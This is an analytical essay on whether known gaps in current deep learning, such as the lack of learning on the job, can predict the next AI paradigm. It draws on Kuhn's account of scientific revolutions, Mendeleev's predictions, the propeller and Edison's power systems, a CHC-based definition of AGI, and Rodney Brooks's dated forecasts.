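# Whether the known gaps in deep learning predict the next AI paradigm

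## Current deep learning, and what would count as a paradigm shift

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the chatbots and coding assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Engineers take a neural network, a large mathematical function with many layers and adjustable numbers, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to reduce the network's errors, instead of writing rules for the task. The method has led AI research for about fifteen years. Other approaches led the field before it and then lost that position, and many researchers expect deep learning, or at least the form companies use now, to lose it too.

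Guesses about what will come next in AI usually start from what present systems lack. For example, they do not learn on the job. After handling a firm's correspondence for a year, a language model can have the same abilities it had on the first day, plus any notes someone has saved for it, whereas a human recruit would have become better at the work. One could infer that the next great change in AI will be a method for learning on the job. The general argument is that if present systems lack something an important goal needs, and the present method cannot supply it, the next method will. Whether this argument works depends partly on history. It also depends on what "the next method" means, because a new method can be hard to distinguish from an improved version of the old one without knowing what the old one consists of.

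### How companies build a leading system

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve to the next layer. The weights, also called parameters, start out random. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, measure the error L, and compute for every weight w how much L would change if w changed slightly. They then move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

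w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Training repeats this update over an enormous number of examples, and the finished network's abilities are stored in the resulting weights.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two recent models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger has 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek estimates that it is three to six months behind the strongest closed models on reasoning tests, so it is a fair example of the current recipe, though not the most advanced one.

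Its network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models since 2017. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes through layers that work in two steps. In the attention step, the network compares each token with the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that match best. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, shows why this is needed with a chicken that did not cross the road because "it" was tired, or because "it" was wet. "It" refers to the chicken in the first case and the road in the second, and only the surrounding words show which. The feed-forward step then transforms each token separately.

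Attention requires a lot of computation for long texts because it compares pairs of tokens. A text of n tokens contains about n²/2 pairs, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons, and a text of a million tokens has half a trillion pairs. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the computation and memory required by compressing the stored record of earlier tokens and, in some layers, consulting only a selection of it. At a million tokens, their larger model uses 27% as much computation per token as the company's previous model, and 10% as much memory for that record. They also reduced the computation in the feed-forward step by using mixture-of-experts, in which the network holds many alternative blocks of weights and a small routing function picks a few of them for each token. The model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, about 3%, for any one token.

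Training begins with pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. DeepSeek pretrained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text in the training corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens. According to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*, an OpenAI vice-president said that training GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September 2026, took more than 100,000 graphics processors.

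A pretrained network continues text well but follows instructions badly. Engineers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because software can check a final answer or test code. DeepSeek's algorithm samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, and training makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely. When software cannot check an answer, a second network estimates its quality. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained one model to imitate them all.

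Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that within the last year these later stages have started to match and overtake pretraining as the most compute-intensive part of the work. The best-known result of these stages is the reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes. Writing out more steps can partly make up for a model's smaller size. DeepSeek's smaller model, with 284 billion weights, came close to the larger one on reasoning tasks when it was allowed to write out more steps, though it stayed behind on factual knowledge. When companies deploy a model, they also connect it to tools such as web search or a program that runs code.

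A model's weights stop changing at release. The model can still learn a task from material in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but this does not change the weights. A successor need not start from the earlier weights either. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its makers intend). These stages match DeepSeek's recipe, but that does not prove that the network is an ordinary transformer.

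### Kuhn's account, and how far AI fits it

Researchers would probably agree on most of this description, but they agree much less on which changes to it would count as a new paradigm. A single DeepSeek report uses the word for the long thinking of reasoning models, the company's own variety of mixture-of-experts, the two-stage schedule of its later training, and learning during use, which the report lists among "future paradigms". A forecast of the next paradigm could be about any of these.

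The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn set out the scientific sense of "paradigm" in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives a field puzzles and the tools for solving them. Most research is work on such puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science. Puzzles that resist solution are anomalies. When they become worrying enough that scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, the field enters a crisis, and if a rival then replaces the paradigm, the change is a revolution. Kuhn added that scientists do not give up a paradigm merely because it fails somewhere. They wait until they have another, and they expect the new one to solve a recognized problem that nothing else solves while keeping most of what the old one could do.

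Kuhn's own cases support reasoning from gaps less than his general account does, in which an anomaly comes first and a new paradigm answers it. He allowed a crisis three endings: the old paradigm solves the problem after all, the problem is set aside for a later generation, or a new paradigm emerges. Many anomalies never cause a crisis. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, and a few people proposed changing the law of gravity. Then Clairaut showed in 1750 that the mathematics used to apply the theory had been wrong and the law could stay. Newton's theory also disagreed with the motion of Mercury, and resolving that discrepancy did take a new theory, general relativity. But the crisis that led to relativity had arisen over other problems, and Mercury had played no part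 in it.

Dhar tells the history of AI in Kuhn's terms, as a series of paradigm shifts, each prompted by a bottleneck. Early programs searched through possible moves in games but had little knowledge of the world. Expert systems supplied knowledge as if-then rules, which specialists and engineers had to write down together, sometimes over years or decades. Machine learning derived the rules from data, but people first had to translate the data, for instance by describing a scan in terms like "inflammation". Deep learning could use the raw scan. Pretrained models, which Dhar counts as a further paradigm, made one system usable for many tasks it hadn't been trained for.

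Dhar's sequence is persuasive, but it was easier to draw up afterwards than it would have been at the time. His text mentions two other bottlenecks that did not point to the method that took over the field. Expert systems handled uncertainty poorly, which led researchers to develop graphical models based on probability theory, but he does not count these as a separate paradigm. Machine learning made systems less transparent, and the next paradigm made this problem worse.

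A more basic difficulty with borrowing from Kuhn is that he was writing about theories of nature. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) examines "model-types", such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines. A model-type functions much like a paradigm, in that researchers committed to one choose problems on which it still does badly, look for solutions within it, and promote the hardware and software it needs. But it is not a theory or a set of hypotheses, at least not in any straightforward way, so an observation can't refute a neural network, only show that it does worse than people hoped or worse than a competitor. Dhar makes a related point using Herbert Simon's phrase "science of the artificial", which means a field that works towards a goal, whereas natural science describes the world as it is. Kuhn also distinguished engineers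 from scientists, because engineers must take on urgent problems whether or not the tools exist. In AI, then, an anomaly is a shortfall against some goal, and people with different goals will see different anomalies.

Contests between AI methods also end differently from those Kuhn described. He held that work under rival paradigms is incommensurable, meaning roughly that the two sides lack a common measure. Rival AI methods can be run on the same test, and deep learning's rise is usually credited to its win in the 2012 round of ImageNet, a yearly contest in classifying photographs. Dotan and Milli think this account is too simple. If one method does better with little data and another with a lot, which one is "better" depends on how much data the test provides. Deep learning does better when data and computing power are plentiful, and the field moved towards tests with more of both as deep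 learning rose. Dotan and Milli reproduce an OpenAI estimate that the computation behind landmark results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months after it. They are right that benchmarks are not neutral. Still, both sides can see when a method loses on a given test, and in that respect disputes in AI remain easier to settle than the ones Kuhn had in mind.

Old methods in AI also tend to survive inside new ones, whereas Kuhn's successor paradigm is incompatible with the one it replaces. Dhar treats pretrained models as a new paradigm, but they run on the deep networks of his previous one. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Computing Community Consortium in the United States, lists four paradigms: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems, statistical machine learning and now deep neural networks.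 It describes each as building on earlier insights. When a reasoning model writes a short program and runs it, it solves part of the problem with explicit symbols and rules, much as researchers in symbolic processing intended. The question of whether an AI paradigm "has been replaced" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which part.

### Evolutions and true shifts

In Google DeepMind's report, Genewein and colleagues draw the line differently. They define the current paradigm much as above, as a pretrained transformer with frozen weights, long reasoning and tools. They see a fairly broad consensus that this will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system with at least median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. The missing ingredients are context of nearly unlimited length, working memory, continual learning (lasting improvement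 from experience after release), and agents that decide well in interactive environments. Because each of these has a very large and active research community with access to the biggest models, they class them as evolutions of the paradigm. They count only more dramatic changes as paradigm shifts, "such as completely novel architectures or optimization procedures", and conclude that predicting these shifts and their impacts is "near impossible".

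If that is a discovery about AI, it is strong evidence against reasoning from gaps. But it may follow from how they sorted the cases. Suppose a researcher correctly predicts, with good arguments, that some method M will replace the transformer. The arguments convince others, who join in and raise money, and in three years M has a large, active community at frontier scale. By the test of community size, M is now an evolution, so when it replaces the transformer two years later, that doesn't count as a paradigm shift. The forecast was right, but M was excluded because the forecast persuaded people. This test leaves only shifts that few people believed in beforehand, and it would be strange if anyone could predict those well.

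The phrase about novel architectures and optimization procedures suggests another test, based on the technique itself regardless of how many people work on it. This test would make the claim falsifiable, but the report does not apply it consistently. It discusses Mamba and S4 under the heading of evolution, although they are architectures whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text and which could remove the need for the transformer's computationally expensive attention. It puts world models, meaning internal models of how an environment will change, in both categories, with explicit representations of them as a possible shift and robust internal ones as a direction for evolving the present paradigm. It also lists reinforcement learning in place of ordinary pretraining as a possible shift, alongside brain-like hardware and analog computing, although reinforcement learning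 already takes up a large and growing share of training.

Some of the pessimism remains whichever test one uses. Genewein and colleagues note that a new paradigm may become recognizable only at sufficient scale, and that reaching that scale would take a lot of extra work and money, possibly with tools better suited to the old paradigm. This implies that the evidence for the right candidate may not exist until someone has funded that work. They also expect the data, computing and energy needs of a new paradigm to be hard to foresee, so a forecaster could name the right method and still be badly wrong about its consequences.

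Jensen and colleagues make a milder claim, without any test of community size. They write that successors to a dominant paradigm are often obvious only in retrospect, partly because researchers are busy exploiting the current one and its early advocates emphasize its strengths. They nevertheless describe six candidates: neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centered and quantum AI. Each had to be a fairly unified and bounded line of research, specify methods as well as goals, and start from a specific technical issue, such as a shortcoming of current systems. Each also had to be possible but not necessarily likely, and Jensen and colleagues say they are not trying to predict the future. Genewein and colleagues classify the candidates differently, treating collectives of many agents as a separate route from paradigm shifts. Both groups present the difficulty of prediction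 as a considered judgement. Testing it would require checking who had named past changes that replaced something important before they happened. Such a test needs a definition of a shift that does not mention whether anyone saw it coming.

### Four hard cases and a working definition

Four changes that have shaped present systems show how much the choice of definition matters. A narrow definition can use the technical wording of DeepMind's report and count only completely novel architectures or optimization procedures. A broad one can follow *DeepSeek-V4*, which applies the word "paradigm" to reasoning models, and count any change that opens a new main way of improving systems, regardless of what it leaves unchanged.

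The transformer counts as a paradigm shift under both the narrow and the broad definition, at least if the word "completely" is not read strictly, since attention is older than the transformer. Training on human feedback counts only under the broad definition. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning steers the model towards answers that score well. This keeps both the transformer and pretraining, so under the narrow definition it is another round of tuning. It meets the broad definition because it let companies train for qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody can write down as a formula.

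Reasoning models divide the definitions in the same way. They are transformers trained by adjusting weights in small steps, but they made thinking time, in addition to size, a way to improve results. Mixture-of-experts, by contrast, changes the architecture by replacing the single feed-forward block that every token used to pass through, but the new blocks do the same job with less computation. In their latest model, DeepSeek's engineers extended this change to the first few layers, which had still used the single block, and they mention it as one adjustment among several.

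| Change | Narrow: completely novel architecture or optimization procedure | Broad: new main way of improving systems | Working: central part of the recipe replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on human feedback | No | Yes | No, a stage added |
| Reasoning models | No | Yes | Not so far |
| Mixture-of-experts | No | Arguable | No, the part is not central |

There has therefore been one shift since 2017 on the narrow definition and three or four on the broad one. On the scale Jensen and colleagues use, there have been none, because their current paradigm of deep neural networks covers all four changes. Estimates of how often shifts come will differ greatly depending on which of these definitions is used.

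From here on, "paradigm shift" has the meaning given in the last column. A paradigm is the combination of architecture, training method and success measure that most leading systems share, and a paradigm shift is the replacement of a central part of it. A part is central if nearly all leading systems have it and a system without it would be a different kind of system. In late 2026, the central parts include the transformer's attention, pretraining by prediction, learning by small changes to the weights, and freezing the weights at release. A part has been replaced when leading systems do its job in another way, so adding a stage alone doesn't count. It doesn't matter how many people worked on the replacement or how long it had been expected.

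Reasoning models are a borderline case under this definition. If reinforcement learning keeps taking a larger share of training, prediction may eventually stop being central, and no single release will mark the change. For now, DeepSeek still pretrains on tens of trillions of tokens and OpenAI still lists pretraining first among the sources of its flagship model, so this report counts reinforcement learning as an added stage that has not replaced any other. Someone who weighs the stages by computing power could reasonably disagree. Any claim that researchers foresaw or missed a shift therefore has to state its definition if a different one would reverse the claim. For example, the claim that reasoning models were a paradigm shift that needed no new architecture holds only on the broad definition.

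Learning on the job could count as a new paradigm or as an extension of the current one. DeepSeek's engineers list it among future paradigms, while Genewein and colleagues consider it an evolution of the present one. Under the working definition, the answer depends on how systems come to do it. If they save notes and read them back into a very long prompt, the recipe stays the same. If their weights keep changing after release, the recipe loses a central part, the freezing of weights, even if many people had been working on that change.

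## What counts as a missing piece

Something a model lacks counts as a missing piece only in relation to a goal. Language models can't smell, but nobody calls that a gap in a coding assistant. Models also don't learn on the job, which matters to someone who wants to replace an accountant but not to someone who wants a better search engine. People usually also compare the model with something else, such as a person who can do the task or a method that does it with less data.

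Even with the goal fixed, "models don't learn on the job" can mean four things. It can mean that a model fails a particular task, such as laying out this month's balance sheet the way a colleague explained last week. It can mean that the model lacks long-term memory, a faculty people have. It can mean that the model manages the work only by rereading a year of correspondence every time, which takes a lot of compute. Or it can be a claim about what a network with fixed weights could ever do, which requires a proof. These claims need different evidence, so showing one doesn't establish the others.

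### Four kinds of gap

Failures on tasks are the easiest gaps to establish. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave language models small exercises with letters, such as naming the letter most likely to be missing from "do_r". OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) got no credit for these exercises, partly because it struggled with the characters within tokens. GPT-5 got full credit in 2025. To show such a failure, a tester needs new examples, since a company may have trained its model on the published ones. The tester also has to check that people pass, and give the model the time and tools it would have in ordinary use. Even then, the result applies only to the system tested, as it was on the date of the test.

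Saying that a model lacks a faculty is a larger claim, because researchers infer a faculty from many tasks. A model that cannot recall yesterday's grocery list might just have trouble with lists. But suppose it also forgets the ending of a story and the name of a person from the day before, yet answers all the same questions correctly when asked a minute after seeing the material in the same conversation. Only the delay has changed, so a lack of long-term memory explains the failures much better than separate weaknesses with lists, stories and names.

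An inefficiency is a gap in the resources a model needs to gain an ability. DeepSeek's larger model, for example, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in eighty years, so the model received several thousand times as much text. This isn't a fair comparison of learning efficiency, because the reader also learns from seeing, hearing and acting, and the model ends up knowing far more facts. Better evidence would be curves showing how well people and models perform on an unfamiliar task after the same amount of practice. Researchers would also have to explain why the difference matters, since a company with plenty of text and money may not care.

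A mathematical limit needs a proof. Suppose a model's weights are fixed and it can read only the last n tokens. Its probabilities for the next token then depend only on the weights and those n tokens. If two customers' histories differ only before those tokens, the model must produce the same probabilities for both. More training before release would change the weights, but the argument holds for any weights. It fails if the model saves a note about each customer and reads it back, because the n tokens can then include information about the earlier events. Such a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 proof, for example, covers networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Showing that a limit is a gap in AI also requires evidence that real systems meet the proof's assumptions and that engineers cannot easily get around them.

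### When gaps predicted well outside AI

In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described three undiscovered elements. He had arranged the known elements by atomic weight, and their chemical properties recurred at intervals, so he could put similar elements in the same column of a table. Some places stayed empty. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, explains that Mendeleev estimated the properties of a missing element from those of its neighbours in the row and column. For example, there were two empty places between zinc, with an atomic weight of 65, and arsenic, at 75. A simplified version of his method, using equal steps between those two weights, gives 68.3 and 71.7 for the missing elements, close to the 68 and 72 he predicted.

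The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered the lighter of the two, gallium, in 1875.

| Property | Mendeleev's prediction | Measured value for gallium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | About 68 | 69.72 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.9 or 6.0 | 5.91 |
| Melting point | Low | 29.8 °C |
| Atoms of metal and oxygen in the oxide | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Density of the oxide (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.88 |

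The Royal Society of Chemistry gives Mendeleev's predicted density for gallium as 5.9, while other accounts give 6.0, and both are very close to the measured value. The prediction apparently did not guide the discovery. Lecoq de Boisbaudran found the element from an unfamiliar line in the spectrum of some zinc, and according to Slate's *Blogging the Periodic Table*, he at first claimed never to have heard of Mendeleev's system. AI forecasts can rarely be tested this cleanly, because a well-known list of gaps attracts money and researchers to the items on it, which can help make the forecast come true.

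Mendeleev's other predictions did less well. Stewart credits him with five lesser successes, which he had mentioned without working out the details, and five failures. All five failures came from one mistake: the table had no proper place for the lanthanides, a long run of very similar metals, and Mendeleev predicted elements for blanks in that region that nothing could fill. The table also lacked a column for the noble gases, such as argon, so it had no blanks for them. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri also counts two imaginary substances that Mendeleev proposed late in life, the ether and coronium, and puts his success rate at about half. Stewart replies that repetitions of one mistake shouldn't count as separate failures, which seems fair as a judgement of Mendeleev. For forecasting, though, it matters that he was good at filling blanks where the table's structure was right but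 couldn't tell from the blanks where it was wrong. A paradigm shift in AI may be more like adding the column for argon than like finding gallium.

In his 1889 lecture *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, Mendeleev acknowledged that the law was a regularity chemists could not yet explain. They still trusted it enough to overrule measurements, doubling uranium's atomic weight from 120 to 240 because of the law "and for no other reason". Later work supported the change. Mendeleev also thought that tellurium had to be lighter than iodine, and welcomed a new measurement that put tellurium near 125. He was wrong about this, since the modern values are 127.6 for tellurium and 126.9 for iodine.

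Gaps in technology can also come from theory. In his 1980 history of the turbojet, Edward Constant introduced the term "presumptive anomaly" for a situation in which an existing technology still works, but science gives engineers reason to think that it will fail under future conditions or that a radically different technology would do much better. His main example is the propeller. A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft while it also goes round, so its speed is

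√(V² + (πND)²)

where V is the speed of the aircraft, N the number of turns per second and D the propeller's diameter. With a three-metre propeller turning 25 times a second on an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second, the tip moves at about 309 metres per second. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second at sea level and 300 at high altitude. The propeller therefore gets into trouble well before the aircraft itself nears the speed of sound. Aerodynamic theory meanwhile implied that a well-shaped aircraft could fly much faster than those of the 1920s, which made the propeller the part that would fail.

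Engineers had evidence from tests as well as theory. A British report of 1919 described a test in which a propeller's tips reached 1,180 feet (360 metres) per second, and found that the usual flow of air broke down as the tips approached the speed of sound. But propellers still served the aircraft of the day well when the inventors of the jet engine started work. Not everyone who knew about the problem knew what to build. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of engine research at the American government's Langley laboratory, describes a hybrid system for high-speed flight that engineers there tried and failed to develop between 1941 and 1943.

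Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, used a military image for a third kind of case. When an army advances along a line, a section that falls behind is a reverse salient. In a growing technological system, a reverse salient is the component that lags and so keeps the whole from reaching its goals. Thomas Edison's early electric systems had workable generators and lamps, but they could supply only customers nearby. To deliver power P at voltage V through a wire of resistance R, a generator must push a current of P/V, and the wire wastes

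P²R/V²

as heat. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts this loss to a hundredth. Household lamps needed a low voltage, however, and engineers had no cheap way to raise the voltage of Edison's direct current for the journey and lower it again at the house. Transformers could do this with alternating current. Hughes thought that engineers could correct some reverse salients within the existing system, while others persisted until a competing system solved them, as alternating current did here.

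Most lists of AI gaps lack calculations. Mendeleev could say roughly what a missing element would weigh. Aircraft designers could work out when propellers would become a problem, and electrical engineers could work out how much a higher voltage would save. They had a theory, or at least a reliable regularity, that connected the missing part to what they already knew. No one can work out from "AI systems lack continual learning" how much a system must retain from a given amount of experience, or how much more useful it would then be. Some gaps are exceptions, such as the computation that attention requires on long texts, which engineers can calculate and treat much as Edison's rivals treated losses in wires. The three historical cases show why a forecaster would want a theory of the gap, but they are famous because they turned out well, so they can't show how often a good theory leads to a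 correct forecast.

### A list derived from human psychology

One way to identify AI's gaps is to borrow a theory of intelligence from psychology. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without referring to the literature on human intelligence tests, although that literature contains a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues do draw on that literature. Their standard for AGI is that a system must at least equal a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental skills, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition.

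Psychologists built that theory mainly through factor analysis. They gave many people a range of tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly. If people who are good at one memory test are usually good at others, those tests probably draw on a common ability. A century of such work produced a hierarchy with broad abilities near the top and narrower ones beneath. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for working out an unstated rule from feedback. They describe the tasks and give examples but set no fixed questions, so assessors can use the best tests available and may reach somewhat different scores.

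| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but storage of new long-term memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They argue that very long prompts hide the problem, because users can paste in what the model should have remembered. They consider this expensive and expect it to fail on work that builds on days or weeks of experience. They suggest a possible remedy, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.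 If leading systems adopted such a module, that would be a paradigm shift under the working definition. The list therefore leads to a candidate for the next paradigm, though the idea for the module comes from knowledge of neural networks, not from the theory of human abilities.

The ten separate scores are more informative than the total, which depends on how they are combined. With equal weights, GPT-5 scores 57%. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities split the rest equally, it would score about 44%. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) would be zero, because one of the scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and warn that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes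 the human theory, which psychologists developed for reasons unrelated to AI, from the tests, weights and pass mark for machines, which were discretionary choices. The long record of research behind the theory therefore supports the list of human abilities much better than it supports the figure of 57%.

A deeper objection is that machines need not have human faculties. Factor analysis works on differences between people. It can show that memory and reasoning vary partly independently, but not that every intelligent system must contain both as separate parts, and it would miss an ability that everyone had to the same degree. Some low scores also look unimportant for the next paradigm. GPT-5 got only 3 points for speed, which includes drawing circles quickly with a mouse, but few people would expect improving that skill to transform AI. A list of human abilities also leaves out things that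 people cannot do, such as running a thousand copies of oneself and pooling what they learn. If the next paradigm depended on something like that, nobody would find it by looking for low scores.

The objection has less force if the goal is to do jobs that people do now. Employers designed those jobs for workers who remember last month, so a lack of long-term memory is likely to cause trouble somewhere. Whether a substitute would be good enough is still disputed. DeepSeek's engineers have already reduced the computing resources needed to read a million tokens, which makes long prompts a better substitute. Thedispute could be tested directly by giving the same months-long job to a system with saved notes, a system that updates its weights and a human newcomer, and comparing how much each improved. If the system with notes improved as much as the newcomer, its lack of memory in the weights would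 still be a difference from people, but it would no longer be a missing piece for that job.

### The gap between a test and the job

Another way to find gaps is to ask what a system still couldn't do after passing the best available test. Forecasters who use the "benchmarks and gaps" argument start with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks used to compare AI agents with human experts. In an early 2025 version of the argument, they gave about even odds that AI would reach the top of RE-Bench by the end of that year. Their endpoint, AI that speeds up progress in algorithms about fivefold, was much more demanding.

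The forecasters then listed the gaps between the test and the endpoint. Real projects take longer, give less clear feedback and involve larger codebases, and an AI researcher would also have to become much cheaper or faster than a human one. They estimated how long each gap would take to close at the pace of 2024, made some allowance for gaps they hadn't thought of, and adjusted for growth in computing power and help from AI itself. They thought it quite plausible that AI would reach the endpoint by the end of 2028, but admitted that they had little data on how fast such gaps close and relied heavily on judgement.

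People who dismiss test scores because real work is different should be able to name the differences that matter and estimate how long they will last. This requires them to be specific. Someone who thinks that AI lacks "research taste", for example, has to consider whether taste comes in degrees, how to measure it, and whether models have already gained some.

A gap that is easy to measure soon becomes a benchmark, and companies train their models to do well on benchmarks. The gaps that remain will tend to be hard to measure, and so hard to train for. Past progress on tests is therefore a biased guide, and the remaining gaps will probably close more slowly. A programmer may find that a model easily beats him in coding contests but cannot do his job for an hour, and his best description of the difference may be that the model lacks judgement about what matters. Listing gaps does not help much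 when they can only be described this vaguely.

The total time also depends on whether researchers can work on the gaps all at once. Four gaps that each take a year to close would take one year in parallel, but four if each has to wait for the one before. A list of gaps doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. The estimates also assume that past speed is relevant to the remaining work. The method's defenders accept that it is weaker if most of the remaining progress depends on paradigm shifts, because steady improvement on today's tests would then be poor evidence of when the necessary idea will arrive.

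## What it means to anticipate a shift

Suppose a researcher predicts that by 2029 leading language models will learn on the job by updating their weights after release, using a learning rule she describes. She has made five claims, and she could be right about some and wrong about others.

| Part of the forecast | Her claim |
|---|---|
| Occurrence | Leading systems will replace a central part of today's recipe |
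| Gap | The change will let models learn on the job |
| Family of methods | Models will do this by updating their weights, not by saving notes |
| Exact method | They will use her learning rule |
| Date | By 2029 |

If she is right about the exact method, she is also right about the family, but she can be right about some of the other parts and wrong about others. Companies might adopt her rule in 2028 because it makes training cheaper, while their models still forget what a user taught them last week. She would then be right about everything except the gap. Or models might learn very well on the job by rereading their own notes. That would close the gap without a paradigm shift, because the weights would stay fixed.

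A forecaster also deserves more credit the more she ruled out. "The next method will be some kind of neural network" names a family of methods, but it would have been true of every major change in language models since 2017. A useful prediction has to exclude a method that informed people at the time thought might come next.

### Brooks's forecast of 2018

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, published *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018. He put dates on dozens of possible events in AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. One entry was the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning", which Brooks expected no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and that papers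 about it had already appeared. He also predicted that people would call many ideas the next big thing before 2023, but that those ideas would fall short.

The entry combines a condition about opinion ("generally agreed upon") with one about technique ("beyond deep learning"). A commenter whom Brooks addressed as Yann immediately objected to the second condition, saying that the general idea of deep learning was not going away and comparing it to the heat engine, which outlasted the steam engine. Brooks replied that he had not meant deep learning would go away. He expected the hype around it to burst and a new "poster child" for AI to take its place, one that applicants to the best graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning.

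In his early reviews, Brooks found nothing that qualified as the next big thing. In January 2021 he wrote that people were coming to understand which capabilities the popular methods lacked, such as "common sense" and "attention". He thought new techniques would probably supply these, and that one of them might be the next big thing. He was reasoning, tentatively, from known gaps to a possible successor. A year later, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) listed transformers, foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and unsupervised learning as candidates, but they all seemed to him to be derivatives of deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he would be "terribly disappointed" and would probably have to give himself a bad grade.

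A month after the release of ChatGPT, Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, discussed a different candidate, neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols. Many people were converging on it because it "addresses things missing in large language models". Brooks saw "a whiff of possibility" in it but did not expect it to stand the test of time.

Rodney Brooks declared his prediction correct in January 2024. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes him saying that large language models (LLMs) had clearly become the next big thing by March 2023, and that the key paper, which introduced the transformer, had come out in 2017. He admitted to some luck, but said he had found the common thread in all of AI's next big things. The Los Angeles Times, in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), credited him with fighting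 hype "one successful prediction at a time". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks still counted both the year and the paper as hits, but wrote that he'd had "no idea it would be LLMs". He explained that he had been forecasting how fast research, hype and deployment move, not what anyone would invent.

Brooks should have given himself the bad grade under the standard he set in January 2022, because language models are deep learning. He describes them this way himself in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), where he traces a single line of research from the first mathematical neurons of 1943, through the standard artificial neuron of 1960 and the image-labelling networks of 2012, to today's language models.

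His reply to Yann offers a better defence. He wrote it before he knew how the forecast would turn out, and it shows that he was predicting a change in what people were excited about. He did well on that reading, but that makes it a forecast about fashion, and a different reading changes the result.

| Reading of the forecast | Has the event happened? | Was 2023–2027 right? |
|---|---|---|
| A new centre of excitement in AI | Yes, language models | Yes |
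| Replacement of a central part of the recipe | Yes, with the transformer | No, it came too early |
| A method that is not deep learning | Not by October 2026 | Open until the end of 2027 |

The middle row uses the working definition of a paradigm shift. The transformer qualifies, but leading language models had switched to it by the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, well before Brooks's window opened. The last row is open only on a literal reading. Brooks himself regards the matter as settled, since he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in July 2026 that he had no unscored predictions left with dates before 2030.

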